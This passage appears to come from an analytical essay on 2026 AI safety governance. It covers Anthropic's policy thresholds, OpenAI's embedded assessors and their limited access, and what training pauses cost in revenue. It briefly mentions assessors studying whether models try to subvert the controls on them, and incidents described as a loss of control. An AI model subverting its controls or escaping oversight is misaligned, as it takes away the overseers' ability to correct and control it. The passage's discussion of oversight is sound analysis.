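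Whether she is right depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. Version 3.4 of the policy requires progress to be double both its old pace and the pace expected without AI. Suppose progress has risen from 10 points a year to 20, and AI is responsible for 6 of the extra 10. Progress would have been 14 points a year without AI, so only the first condition is met. Both are met if AI is responsible for all 10 extra points. Anthropic has to make this judgement under the kind of pressure Karnofsky described, and a good deal of money depends on the answer.

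OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, it named four assessors:

- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
- **Apollo Research** will place six people in the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain the limits of its work publicly.
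- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

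Ordinary employees work under much looser conditions than the assessors do. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone who is not on an approved list. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, points out in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR's assignment is smaller than the one METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

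Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since evaluators who can speak only to approved staff and cannot read the company's messages have less access than employees.

Outside pressure clearly played some part in the agreements. OpenAI linked the programme to its promises under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI on the day of the announcement, and the state's Attorney General called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But the suit can't have been the only cause, because Transluce had announced its agreement three days earlier.

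Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of its recent revenue.

### How much restraint cost

The theory of structural inertia predicts that changes to the core put an organisation at risk, but there is no sign of that in revenue so far. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, while reports in mid-August had put it at just over $40 billion. A rise that steep in about seven weeks suggests that the two figures may measure different things. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue also ran at close to $70 billion a year, slightly above the $65 billion a source gave Reuters for the end of July. Nobody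 has audited these latest figures.

A pause also takes time to affect revenue. Customers in September were paying for models that the companies had trained months earlier, so two weeks of training lost in the summer would show up in revenue only when the next model arrived late. And revenue might have grown even faster without the pauses.

A rough calculation suggests that a delay alone is bearable. Suppose Tarnfield earns $1 billion a week and its next model would raise this by 10%. A six-week delay would cost it $600 million, a little over 1% of a year's revenue. If a rival used those six weeks to take 5% of Tarnfield's existing customers permanently, Tarnfield would lose another $2.6 billion every year. The greater danger therefore comes from competitors. OpenAI was lucky that its closest competitor was also pausing in the summer of 2026, and General Motors may have been lucky in the same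 way.

The pauses are also a poor test of the theory, which concerns lasting changes. The permanent security rules are a better test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to review its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely restart, and many teams had to rebuild theirs before continuing. This looks much like the cascade that Hannan and colleagues described. So far, two of the richest companies in the industry have gone through such disruption without obvious harm, but both stopped for days or weeks rather than the years that Anthropic's old policy might have required.
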